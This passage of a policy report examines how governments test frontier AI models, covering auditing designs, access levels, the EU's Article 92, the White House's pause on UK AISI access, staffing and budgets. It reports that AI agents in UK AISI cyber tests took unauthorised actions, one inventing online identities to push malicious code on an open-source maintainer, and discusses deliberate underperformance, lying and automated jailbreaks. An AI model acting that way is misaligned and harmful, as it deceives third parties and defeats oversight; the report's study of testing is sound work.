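| **Cost** | Taxpayers fund a permanent team | About $300,000 for a short audit to several million dollars a year | Low for the state, which mostly reads reports |
| **Speed** | Often only weeks before a release | From a few weeks to continuous monitoring | Doesn't delay releases, but may reveal problems too late |
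| **Authority** | Advice only in the UK and US; fines and restrictions in the EU | None, unless a law or a customer requires the audit | Fines for breaking the law or the developer's own promises |

A country can combine these designs, because they serve different purposes. Government testers can measure what a model can do, including by using secret information. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, and a disclosure law lets the public read those rules and lets courts enforce them.

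The papers on auditing, embedded assessment and "trust but verify" all give outside assessors a large role, but any two of them share at least one author, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

### Microsoft's case for mandatory government tests

On 8 December 2026 Microsoft proposed one such combination in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026): developers' own tests, assessments by qualified third parties and government tests for the most serious risks. It would require a government test before release at the "true frontier". According to Constantin's *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* (2026), Microsoft also wants the US government to be able to halt a release, and its president, Brad Smith, hopes for a law in the first half of 2027. Smith argued that voluntary disclosure requirements were not enough, according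 to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026).

Microsoft's reasons are that the most advanced models may have new capabilities, that people understand these models' risks less well, and that governments have useful expertise and sensitive data. The first two are good reasons to make outside testing compulsory, but only the third favours having governments do it.

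Microsoft also has a commercial interest in such a law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, and officials later pressed OpenAI to hold back another (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *the US is regulating AI with rules nobody can read* (2026) reports that Smith thought the government was right to act on the security concern but complained that "without rules, businesses can't plan". Microsoft works closely with both companies, so it would benefit from knowing in advance which tests a model must pass. It already has a May agreement with CAISI, and ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that it has also agreed to let UK AISI test its models before release. A legal duty might therefore require little more of Microsoft while binding its rivals too.

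Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, suspects Microsoft of "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Microsoft's testing plan doesn't fit that charge well, because it covers only the most advanced models and exempts those with published weights, to spare smaller developers. Microsoft also wants cloud providers to identify the customers who use AI models, a duty that would apply to Microsoft too. The exemption for published weights is harder to defend, because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

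### What a government cannot buy

Microsoft says governments can build on methods that industry has already developed, as long as they keep authority over requirements and important decisions. The British government is trying to develop a private market in AI assurance, which means independent checks that buyers of AI can rely on. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes an £11 million innovation fund and a government estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The estimate is ambitious for a sector that now adds a little over £1 billion a year to the economy.

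Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to support this market, though ministers would first have to widen its remit. UK AISI would help decide what checks AI needs before it is used in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify firms to carry them out. New firms could save money by using Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. The plan moves much of the testing to private companies but still relies on public experts to decide what to test.

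A government that buys all its tests also needs people who can judge the results. Suppose one firm tests a model and finds no evidence that it can help with new kinds of cyber attack, while another firm finds that it can. Someone has to ask how many attempts each firm allowed, what tools it gave the model and whether the model could have helped but refused. An official who has never run such a test may not know to ask. The government could hire a third firm to settle it, but then it would have to judge that firm's work as well.

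Checking auditors takes far less work than replacing them. Suppose, for illustration, that a public team has a 10% chance of repeating each of an auditor's tests. If the auditor has distorted the results of ten tests, the team has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of repeating at least one of them. Test results for AI models vary by chance, so one mismatch wouldn't prove dishonesty, but several in the same direction would justify an investigation. Public testers also need regular practice to repeat tests well, so a team that only reads other people's reports would gradually lose its skill.

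Governments therefore need their own staff to check auditors and to run tests that depend on classified knowledge of weapons or cyber attacks. Ministers also need advisers who can examine a model at short notice and have no clients in the industry. When the Commerce Department decided to force Anthropic's models off the market, for example, someone had to judge how serious the cybersecurity risk was. There may be no time to hire a contractor for such a decision.

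Most other tests don't need public employees. Private auditors can measure a model's general abilities, attack its ordinary safeguards, examine whether a chatbot encourages delusions and inspect a company's security. They can also test whether a model deceives its operators, since this requires skill and access but no state secrets. But the auditors must be independent, and the September accord and the Illinois law both leave developers to hire their own. Until somebody else assigns and pays the auditors, a government team has good reason to repeat some of the tests that private firms could do.

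## Getting access to the models

A government team needs access to a model before it can repeat the developer's tests or run its own. The developer controls everything beyond the public product, including early copies of the model and its training records.

### What a tester can ask for

Testers with the least access use only the public product. This shows what ordinary users can get the model to do, including by tricking it, and adds no risk for the developer. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the product's safeguards hide how capable the model is, and that limits on the number of requests can leave testers with too few results. Testers who rely on the public product also find any dangers only after its release.

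Testers who get an early version of a model can find a problem while the developer still has time to fix it or delay the launch. By sharing the model early, the developer risks leaks about an unreleased product and bad news just before launch. The testers' conclusions apply only to the version they saw, and developers may change a model considerably in the last weeks before release.

The developer can also switch off the filters or supply a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers can then measure the safeguards' effect by running the same tasks with and without them. If a hypothetical model completed 60% of a set of hacking tasks without safeguards and 2% with them, public safety would depend almost entirely on the safeguards and on nobody stealing the model.

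This is also the version a criminal would most want, and it can cause problems during testing. In late July 2026, UK AISI ran 122 cyber tests with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. AI agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of them, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code. The attempt failed, and UK AISI found no real-world harm.

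Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often hide some or all of it from users, partly because rivals could use it to train their own models. Testers who can read the reasoning can better tell whether a model lacked an ability, refused to use it or deliberately underperformed. If a model gets a chemistry question wrong, for example, its reasoning may contain the right answer and a decision to withhold it. The reasoning can leave out what actually led to the answer, however, so it isn't proof.

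Testers may also ask for the probability that the model assigned to each word it could have written. Suppose a model gives a short, dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of never seeing that answer, but could calculate its probability directly from the word probabilities. Sharing these probabilities is risky for the developer because outsiders can use them to work out parts of the model's design.

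Fine-tuning means training the model a little more on examples that the tester chooses. It can bring out abilities that safety training suppressed, so it gives a better estimate of the most a malicious user could do with the model. Fine-tuning matters most in tests of models that customers can fine-tune or whose weights are public. The developer has to worry about the tester's notes, because a record of which examples broke the safety training would help an attacker.

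Testers can examine a model in the most ways when they have access to its weights and internal calculations. They can look for internal signs that the model is lying or deliberately underperforming, and find weaknesses that questioning alone would not reveal. A leak of the weights would be disastrous for the developer, because anyone who obtained them would have the whole model. But testers can work without their own copy, either in the developer's offices or through software that lets them study the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

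Information about training helps with all of these tests. If a developer removed papers on dangerous viruses from the training data, a model's failure on virology questions is easier to believe. If the training data included the test questions, a high score may only show that the model memorised them. Developers treat this information as a trade secret and sometimes offer assurances instead. OpenAI, for example, assured the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results, but did not share those results.

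### How much access and time is enough

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels, which they base on depth of access, information and time:

- Access Level 1 lets testers question the model before release, with and without safeguards, and read its reasoning. They also get basic facts about the training data and a description of the safeguards. This may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model.
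- Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, the responses of the safety filters and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests. It suits a model that is much more capable than the last one.
- Access Level 3 adds the model's internal calculations, a breakdown of the training data and the developer's full test reports. It suits cases in which the decision to release depends on the result.

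The first two levels include at least 20 business days of testing, and the third includes more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think companies could offer level 2 today with little added security risk. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the British and American testers several versions of their safeguards, with details of the design and known weaknesses. The two companies reported this work in October 2025, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

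The case for level 3 is less certain. Studies of models with public weights have found that internal access reveals harmful behaviour that questioning misses, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried this method on a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private. The results may well apply to closed models too, since both kinds work in much the same way. Someone would still have to show that the extra findings justify the extra risk of theft.

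The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, treats 20 days as long enough for most evaluations. Testers have often had much less. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In one to three weeks, testers can run their existing tests and catch obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests for the model or repeat ones that went wrong.

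A short test is therefore more useful when it finds something than when it finds nothing. If testers take three days to get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the finding is as good as it would have been on the twentieth day. If they find nothing in three days, they may have run out of time. Longer tests give testers more time but take up the developer's staff time and may delay a launch, and 20 days is a judgement about that trade-off. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues do not measure how much more testers find in the fourth week than in the first.

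### What voluntary agreements leave to the company

UK AISI tests unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers under voluntary agreements. On 8 July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Parliament that the institute had pre-release access to recent core frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The first American agreements, made in August 2024, allowed the US AI Safety Institute to test major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute lists an evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it conducted jointly with the American institute before the model's release and published that November.

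Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) would do the testing under CAISI. The group draws on several departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, so one agreement can give experts from much of the government access to a model. This arrangement also means more people handle a model with few or no safeguards.

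The US government did not disclose the terms of these agreements, so if a company hands over a model three days before launch, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken its promise. Without a law, the company decides which models to submit, in what version, how early and with how much information, and it can stop submitting them altogether.

American companies have less freedom than this suggests. The executive order of June 2026 promised a voluntary process and no licensing. But later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, Semafor reported. The request came two weeks after the export-control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said at the time that the voluntary framework did not exist yet. A company considering whether to refuse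 CAISI therefore also had to consider how the rest of the government might react.

The framework the White House finished in August has another gap, because it applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Anyone can test a model with public weights after its release, and in more depth than most closed models allow, but by then the developer can no longer withdraw it.

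### The EU's power to demand access

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the EU AI Office a legal route to a model. The process works as follows:

1. The Office asks the developer for documents. Before it requests the model, it can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.
2. The Office can decide to evaluate the model if the documents don't settle whether the developer is obeying the Act. For the most capable models, it can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
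3. The Commission sends the developer a request for access, which must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines. It can ask to use the model through an online interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
4. The Office runs the evaluation, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do it.
5. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also restrict the model or take it off the European market.

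A developer that refuses access, deliberately or through negligence, risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's main rules for these models. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be 3% of turnover, or €600 million. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. For models that were already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems but not the Commission's power to enforce the duties described here. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92, so it is still unclear how quickly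 a company would comply or how much access it would give.

The Act leaves room for argument about what access is required and when. It mentions source code but not weights, written reasoning or versions without safeguards, and it leaves each deadline to the Commission. The Code of Practice is more specific, since it calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think their level 1 is the minimum that meets this standard, but acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation.

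Article 92 also doesn't guarantee the Office a chance to test a model before release. The Office needs a reason to start the process, and the steps take time, whereas UK AISI's agreements are meant to give it routine access to new models. So far the voluntary route has produced many tests and the legal route apparently none, though the legal route is only four months old. The advantage of the legal route is that a company can't end it by withdrawing consent.

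### The White House and the British testers

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for a limited group of approved partners. UK AISI had not tested it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says this was the first time the institute had been excluded from pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The Financial Times had reported that similar American organisations got access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) says the refusal raised fears in London that Washington alone would review frontier AI.

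The reason may be that, according to Anthropic's announcement, only American organisations could use the model, and the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report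 to Bloomberg on 25 September.

The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense, because if a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, every extra person with access adds a little risk until someone has fixed those flaws. But UK AISI is part of an allied government, had handled dangerous models before, and might have found problems that the American reviewers missed.

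The official's second reason was that "they're American companies", and the official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with Narayan's evidence in July that UK AISI was getting recent American models before release. The policy may have been newer than the official implied, or the companies may not have followed it until September.

The White House had asked for only a delay, but a delay can be enough to prevent a pre-release test. The June order envisages up to 30 days of American access before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners. If UK AISI then took the 20 business days (about 28 calendar days) in the Code of Practice, the two reviews could last nearly two months. Companies that launch new models every few weeks are unlikely to wait that long. The institute could still test the public versions after launch, but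 with their safeguards on.

It isn't clear how far each company complied. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, and Stan notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats the models launched on 22 September as covered by the request, which would mean Anthropic had refused for the second time in a month.

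On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. According to the summary in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again share unreleased models with UK AISI without getting into trouble with the administration. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan and includes Google DeepMind among the companies whose models the institute could test again, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report.

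Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the interruption probably lasted longer. Butcher says the White House's instruction led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, which launched 40 days before the Telegraph report. Neither report gives the date of the request or says whether UK AISI later received the models it had missed.

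Sources also disagree about how firm the instruction was. Politico called it a request, while Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop. The difference may not have mattered much to Anthropic. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Given these restrictions and the June export controls, Anthropic had good reason to expect that a request it ignored could become an order.

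UK AISI therefore lost access although it had no dispute with the companies. Its agreements depend on the goodwill of both American developers and the American government. This is a problem for any country with a testing body but no frontier developer of its own.

### Should Britain make testing a legal duty?

The British government planned in 2024 to put UK AISI on a statutory footing but has not done so. Narayan defended the voluntary system in the summer of 2026 but did not rule out a law. He told Paul Sandle of Reuters that if regulation began to seem useful, "of course, we will look at it".

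The main argument against a legal duty is that UK AISI would lose the companies' cooperation. Companies risk little by being open with a partner that cannot punish them. They have shown UK AISI known weaknesses in their safeguards, which few firms would volunteer to a regulator that could fine them for those weaknesses. Once the law lists what a company must provide, its lawyers may stop it from providing anything else. Engineers who used to answer a tester's questions the same afternoon might have to clear every reply with the legal department.

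This worry is reasonable, and supporters of placing assessors inside companies have a similar one about reporting findings to the authorities. But it is mostly a prediction. The EU may provide some evidence, because the companies that cooperate with UK AISI are now also subject to Article 92. If they become noticeably more guarded with European officials, that would support the prediction.

Supporters of a duty can reply that cooperation has already failed once, for reasons unrelated to UK AISI's behaviour. A law could set only a minimum, such as access to every new frontier model for 20 business days before its British release, and leave deeper access to agreement. To encourage companies to stay candid, Parliament could give the power to issue fines to a separate regulator and bar UK AISI from passing on what companies tell it voluntarily, although companies might not trust this separation.

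A British duty would not necessarily have helped in September. If American law forbids a company to share a model abroad and British law requires it to, the company can obey both by not releasing the model in Britain. Anthropic and OpenAI could give up British sales for a few weeks more easily than they could defy their own government. Losing the much larger EU market would be a stronger threat, but Article 92 could create the same conflict with American law. A duty would work better against a developer that simply didn't want to be tested, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have refused UK AISI for that reason.

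Parliament would also have to decide what companies must submit. eWeek notes that a law could cover only the underlying model, or also an agent with tools, passwords and permission to act on other computers. The July tests suggest that covering agents matters, because the harm the Mythos agent attempted depended on internet access. But a company can connect the same model to new tools every week, so a duty to submit every combination would be unworkable.

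In October Narayan was preparing to say in a speech that frontier AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. The Telegraph expected him to announce narrower legal changes, which would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches but would not give UK AISI a right to test anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted, and want it to develop work that depends less on such access, for example research on identifying and tracing AI agents.

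## Hiring and keeping the staff

Access to a model is useful only to a team that can test it. Few people have the skills, and AI companies often pay them many times what a government can.

### The jobs to fill

A body that tests whether models help with cyber attacks and with chemical and biological weapons needs at least these people:

- Machine-learning researchers draw out the most a model can do. They also judge whether a failure shows a limit of the model or a fault in the test.
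- Engineers build the test environments. One of UK AISI's cyber tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, according to The Star. Someone has to build that network and reset it after every attempt.
- Cyber specialists choose realistic attacks and judge whether a model's success would carry over to a defended network.
- Chemists and biologists judge whether a model's instructions would work. At CAISSI they also evaluate models that predict and design biological molecules, as NIST explains on its careers page.
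- Statisticians work out how large a study must be and how far to trust the result. For example, a study needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in novices' success from 15% to 25%.
- Security staff protect unreleased models, classified information and the team's own test questions.
- Policy staff turn results into advice that a minister can use. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead* advert asked for a deep understanding of how Whitehall, the centre of British government, works.

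Engineers do a large share of this work. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates hiring in the British civil service, publishes some of UK AISI's senior appointments. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people for April to October 2025, seven of them engineers or managers of engineers. The others include a head of testing, a data scientist and a chief information security officer. No job title mentions chemistry, biology or cyber attacks, but the list leaves out anyone whose name is confidential.

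### Headcounts and budgets

The investor Ian Hogarth wrote in the *Fourth progress report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023 to set up what became the institute. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. In July 2026 DSIT (2026) reported more than 100 technical staff.

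The AI Security Institute also employs policy, operations and national security staff. Its June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*, gives a total of about 200, so The Star's figure of roughly 100 employees probably covers only technical staff. In August 2025 the institute reported about 250 people, 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Either the total has since fallen or the institute now counts differently. The institute puts its funding at £66 million a year (about $89 million) as of 2026.

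CAISI has much less money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre's allocation was $10 million a year and that it had lost staff. IFP, an American think tank, counts $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year because it includes half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. It also estimates that one technical post costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the whole $10 million would pay for 28 technical staff.

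*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026) presents a request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million for the 2027 fiscal year. A bill in the US House of Representatives would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (July 2026).

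Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the EU AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026. More than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, which deals with the most advanced models, and most of those had technical backgrounds. A month later, Stan (2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Office is the only body that can demand access to a model, but even by the higher count it has fewer than half as many technical staff as UK AISI.

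The Commission expects to add about 40 posts during 2027 across the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, which together employed 71 people in the summer of 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would still leave them well short of the 160 supervisory staff by 2030 that the policy group Pour Demain recommends, a figure cited by Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

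Smaller institutes have funding closer to CAISI's. Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute, or about US$7 million a year. Singapore's institute grew out of a university research centre that the government set up in 2022 with S$50 million.

### Pay and hiring outside the usual rules

As of May 2026, UK AISI paid staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000). The Star reports that many of its staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The salary is still high for the British government. In February 2026, DSIT offered up to £174,000 for a director general in charge of all its work on AI and emerging technology (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*).

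The institute reaches its figure by adding an allowance to the base salary. In a 2025 advert reposted by the jobs site Taffin, the top package consisted of a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230, more than half of the total.

CAISI offered $120,579 to $195,200 for a research scientist in December 2025, according to NIST (2025). The EU AI Office offered about $55,000 to $120,000 for its 2025 vacancies, though EU staff pay little tax.

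Hiring speed matters as well as pay. British law requires the civil service to hire on merit after a fair and open competition, which takes time. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates this hiring, explains in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that the people UK AISI wanted were used to starting a new job within a week of applying.

The law lets the Commission grant exceptions to open competition when the needs of the civil service justify them. A department normally needs the Commission's approval for each senior appointment it makes this way. In 2024 DSIT argued that UK AISI's work was urgent and that the rest of government lacked the necessary skills. The Commission tried out "class approvals" for the institute instead. It set conditions in advance on the type of role and how the institute assessed candidates, including several technical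 and behavioural interviews. Within those conditions, the institute could fill a small number of posts without seeking approval for each person.

The institute had to report its appointments. The Commission published the most senior appointments and checked that the institute kept to the conditions. Once this had worked for a while, the Commission raised the number of posts, and it has since offered the same approach to other organisations.

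This account comes from the regulator that designed the scheme, and it gives no figures for how long hiring now takes. The institute has grown faster than the EU AI Office, but it also had more money, offered higher pay and could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. The Commission hires only EU citizens and is under informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Its hiring process takes several months, and Transformer reports that some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. At least two of the Office's staff left for UK AISI in 2025.

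Security clearance can delay new staff even when hiring is quick. A 2025 UK AISI advert reposted by Jobijoba required a clearance for which applicants normally need two years of UK residence. A researcher who has just moved from California might pass the interviews in a week but have to wait much longer to work on classified threats.

### Two-year tours of duty

All 15 senior appointments on the Commission's 2025 list were temporary and lasted 24 months. Stuart (2024), the Commission's head, reminded departments that its initial approvals run for up to two years. Some of the institute's staff call their time there a "tour of duty". Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, used the same phrase in July 2026 to describe the kind of recruitment he wants at the American centre.

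Short tours make a large pay cut easier to accept, because the cut lasts only two years. They also bring in people who know how companies currently train and test models, which a career official would struggle to learn from outside. As tests change, the institute can replace departing staff with people who have different skills, without making anyone redundant.

The main drawback is turnover. If each of 100 technical staff left after exactly two years, the institute would have to replace 50 a year. If each newcomer needed three months to become fully useful, technical staff would spend an eighth of their time learning the job. Departing staff also take with them their knowledge of why a test works as it does. A successor who changes the test without that knowledge may make this year's results impossible to compare with last year's.

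Real turnover is probably lower, because "initial" approval implies that some people stay longer. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, joined in October 2023 and was still there in 2026. NIST has advertised a post that it could extend to four years. A testing body could reasonably use short appointments for most researchers while keeping a permanent core of engineers, statisticians and security staff, whose knowledge of the systems is hardest to replace.

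### Staff who come from developers and return to them

Many of the best-qualified testers have worked for the companies whose models they test. Leung led a team at OpenAI, and UK AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the United States, the Commerce Department briefly chose a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher to run CAISI, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

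Shares are the simplest conflict of interest to resolve, because the employee can sell them. Hogarth, who now chairs UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The Star was reporting that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Few governments can expect every recruit to give up so much, so an employee who keeps shares in a developer should not test its models or those of its rivals.

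A testing body has to ask its staff about conflicts of interest to find them. NIST's *Biologist Lead* advert, for a post leading chemical and biological evaluations, required a financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. Ethics officials can act on these disclosures, but the public cannot check whether they do because the disclosures are confidential.

A future job is a harder problem, because the tester has nothing to declare yet. Someone with a two-year contract may start looking for work after 18 months, and the obvious employers are the developers. They might hesitate to write a damning report about one of them. The prospect of a job can also make testers look harder for flaws, since finding one that a company's own staff missed is a good way to impress the company. Once hired, a former tester who knows how the government's tests work could help a developer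 prepare for them, much as Volkswagen's engineers prepared for emissions tests.

Under Britain's Business Appointment Rules, the government can require officials who leave for outside jobs to wait before starting, or forbid them to work on certain matters. The AI Security Institute's *People Operations Lead* advert lists applying these rules among the job's duties. In August 2026 the Civil Service Commission began publishing monthly figures on how long it takes to process applications from senior civil servants and special advisers, but these don't measure whether the system prevents favouritism.

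A long waiting period would give more protection but would deter recruits who plan to return to industry. A milder rule would bar staff from testing their former employer's models for a year or two. A large team can manage that easily, but in a team with four machine-learning researchers, two of them from OpenAI, it would halve the number available to test OpenAI's models.

### What a testing body can buy in

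A government can avoid some of these problems by paying others for specialised work or sharing it with them. CAISSI shared the work on DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, with the company Scale AI, which released it on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a joint research agreement, announced in February 2025, under which the government chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of the risks, and Scale contributed its experience of building tests.

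The benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules, which experts selected and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked. Each question, such as how to synthesise a particular protein, could have a good or a harmful purpose. When Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark, they typically got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose.

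CAISSI got DualChem, a chemistry test, through a partnership, without having to recruit everyone who wrote and reviewed it. Outsourcing makes sense for question sets, expert reviews and standard software, which take a lot of labour but may not need secret knowledge. It isn't necessarily quick, though, as DualChem came out 20 months after the partnership was announced.

The government also loses some control over who sees the questions. Scale kept them out of public view so that models could not learn them in training, but its own staff know them. Scale also works for private clients, and in June 2025 Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49% stake in the company. There is no sign that anyone has misused the questions, but a test written inside government would not raise this worry.

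The people who wrote the test also understand its limits best. Scale's research lead said her team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model, but a score on 600 questions measures only the model's knowledge. CAISI needs its own chemist or statistician to notice that difference. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, agrees that the government must analyse the results and make the decisions. He also says Scale could build such tests "over and over again" in other fields, which would bring the company more business.

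### What a minimal team would cost

Suppose a government wants the smallest team that can test one model at a time for two risks, cyber attacks and chemical or biological weapons. It might hire four machine-learning researchers, four engineers, three cyber specialists, three chemists and biologists, one statistician and one security officer. A director, two policy advisers and an operations manager would bring the total to 20.

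IFP assumes that each post at the American centre costs about $350,000, based on a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and the agency's running costs.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 16 people at $350,000 | $5.6 million |
| Other staff | 4 people at $350,000 | $1.4 million |
| Other overheads | 10% of staff costs | $0.7 million |
| Contracts and grants | 10% of staff costs and overheads | $0.8 million |
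| Compute | 8% of staff costs and overheads | $0.6 million |
| **Total** | | **$9.1 million** |

Salaries would cost about the same in Britain, since UK AISI's ceiling of £145,000 is worth almost exactly the salary that IFP assumes.

Some of these assumptions are shaky. IFP acknowledges that a single rate for everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. The share budgeted for compute may be far too low for long cyber tests. IFP also assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical staff and says this is in line with UK AISI, but UK AISI's own figures suggest a ratio of about one to one. With 16 support staff instead of four, each at half the cost of a technical post, the total would be $10.9 million.

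The team would also be vulnerable to departures. It would lose a third of its expertise in chemistry and biology if one biologist left, and nobody could cover for its statistician. At 20 business days per model, it could test about 12 models a year, with no time left to design new tests.

Even so, this team would use about 90% of CAISI's $10 million, and CAISI must also assess foreign models, write guidelines and work with industry. IFP estimates that a limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year and one that fulfilled its whole remit would need $84 million. IFP is campaigning for a larger budget, but its lower figure is close to what the administration has requested. Canada's institute could not afford the minimal team at American prices, while UK AISI could pay for it with about a tenth of its budget.

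## How much compute the tests need

The minimal team's budget includes $0.6 million a year for compute, the computing power that runs the models and the tests. Whether that is enough depends mainly on how long testers let a model work on each task. They measure this in tokens, the pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that a model reads and writes.

### Which tests need a supercomputer

Testing a closed model takes no special hardware, because the model runs on the developer's machines. The testers send it requests over the internet and pay by the token.

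Practice networks, or cyber ranges, run on ordinary servers that a testing body can rent. The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network, involves about 20 computers, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Running ten attempts at once would require ten copies of the network, or about 200 simulated computers. Testers also have to keep AI agents from getting out of the test environment. UK AISI gives away its software for isolating such tests and has helped CAISI adopt it.

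Automated attacks on safeguards send a model many versions of a forbidden request and build on those that come closest to working. UK AISI's *Blog* lists one such technique, from February 2026, that produces "universal jailbreaks", wordings that get past a model's protections on many different requests. Against a closed model, these attacks mostly use up the tester's request budget. Attacks that rely on a model's internal calculations also require its weights and the chips to run it.

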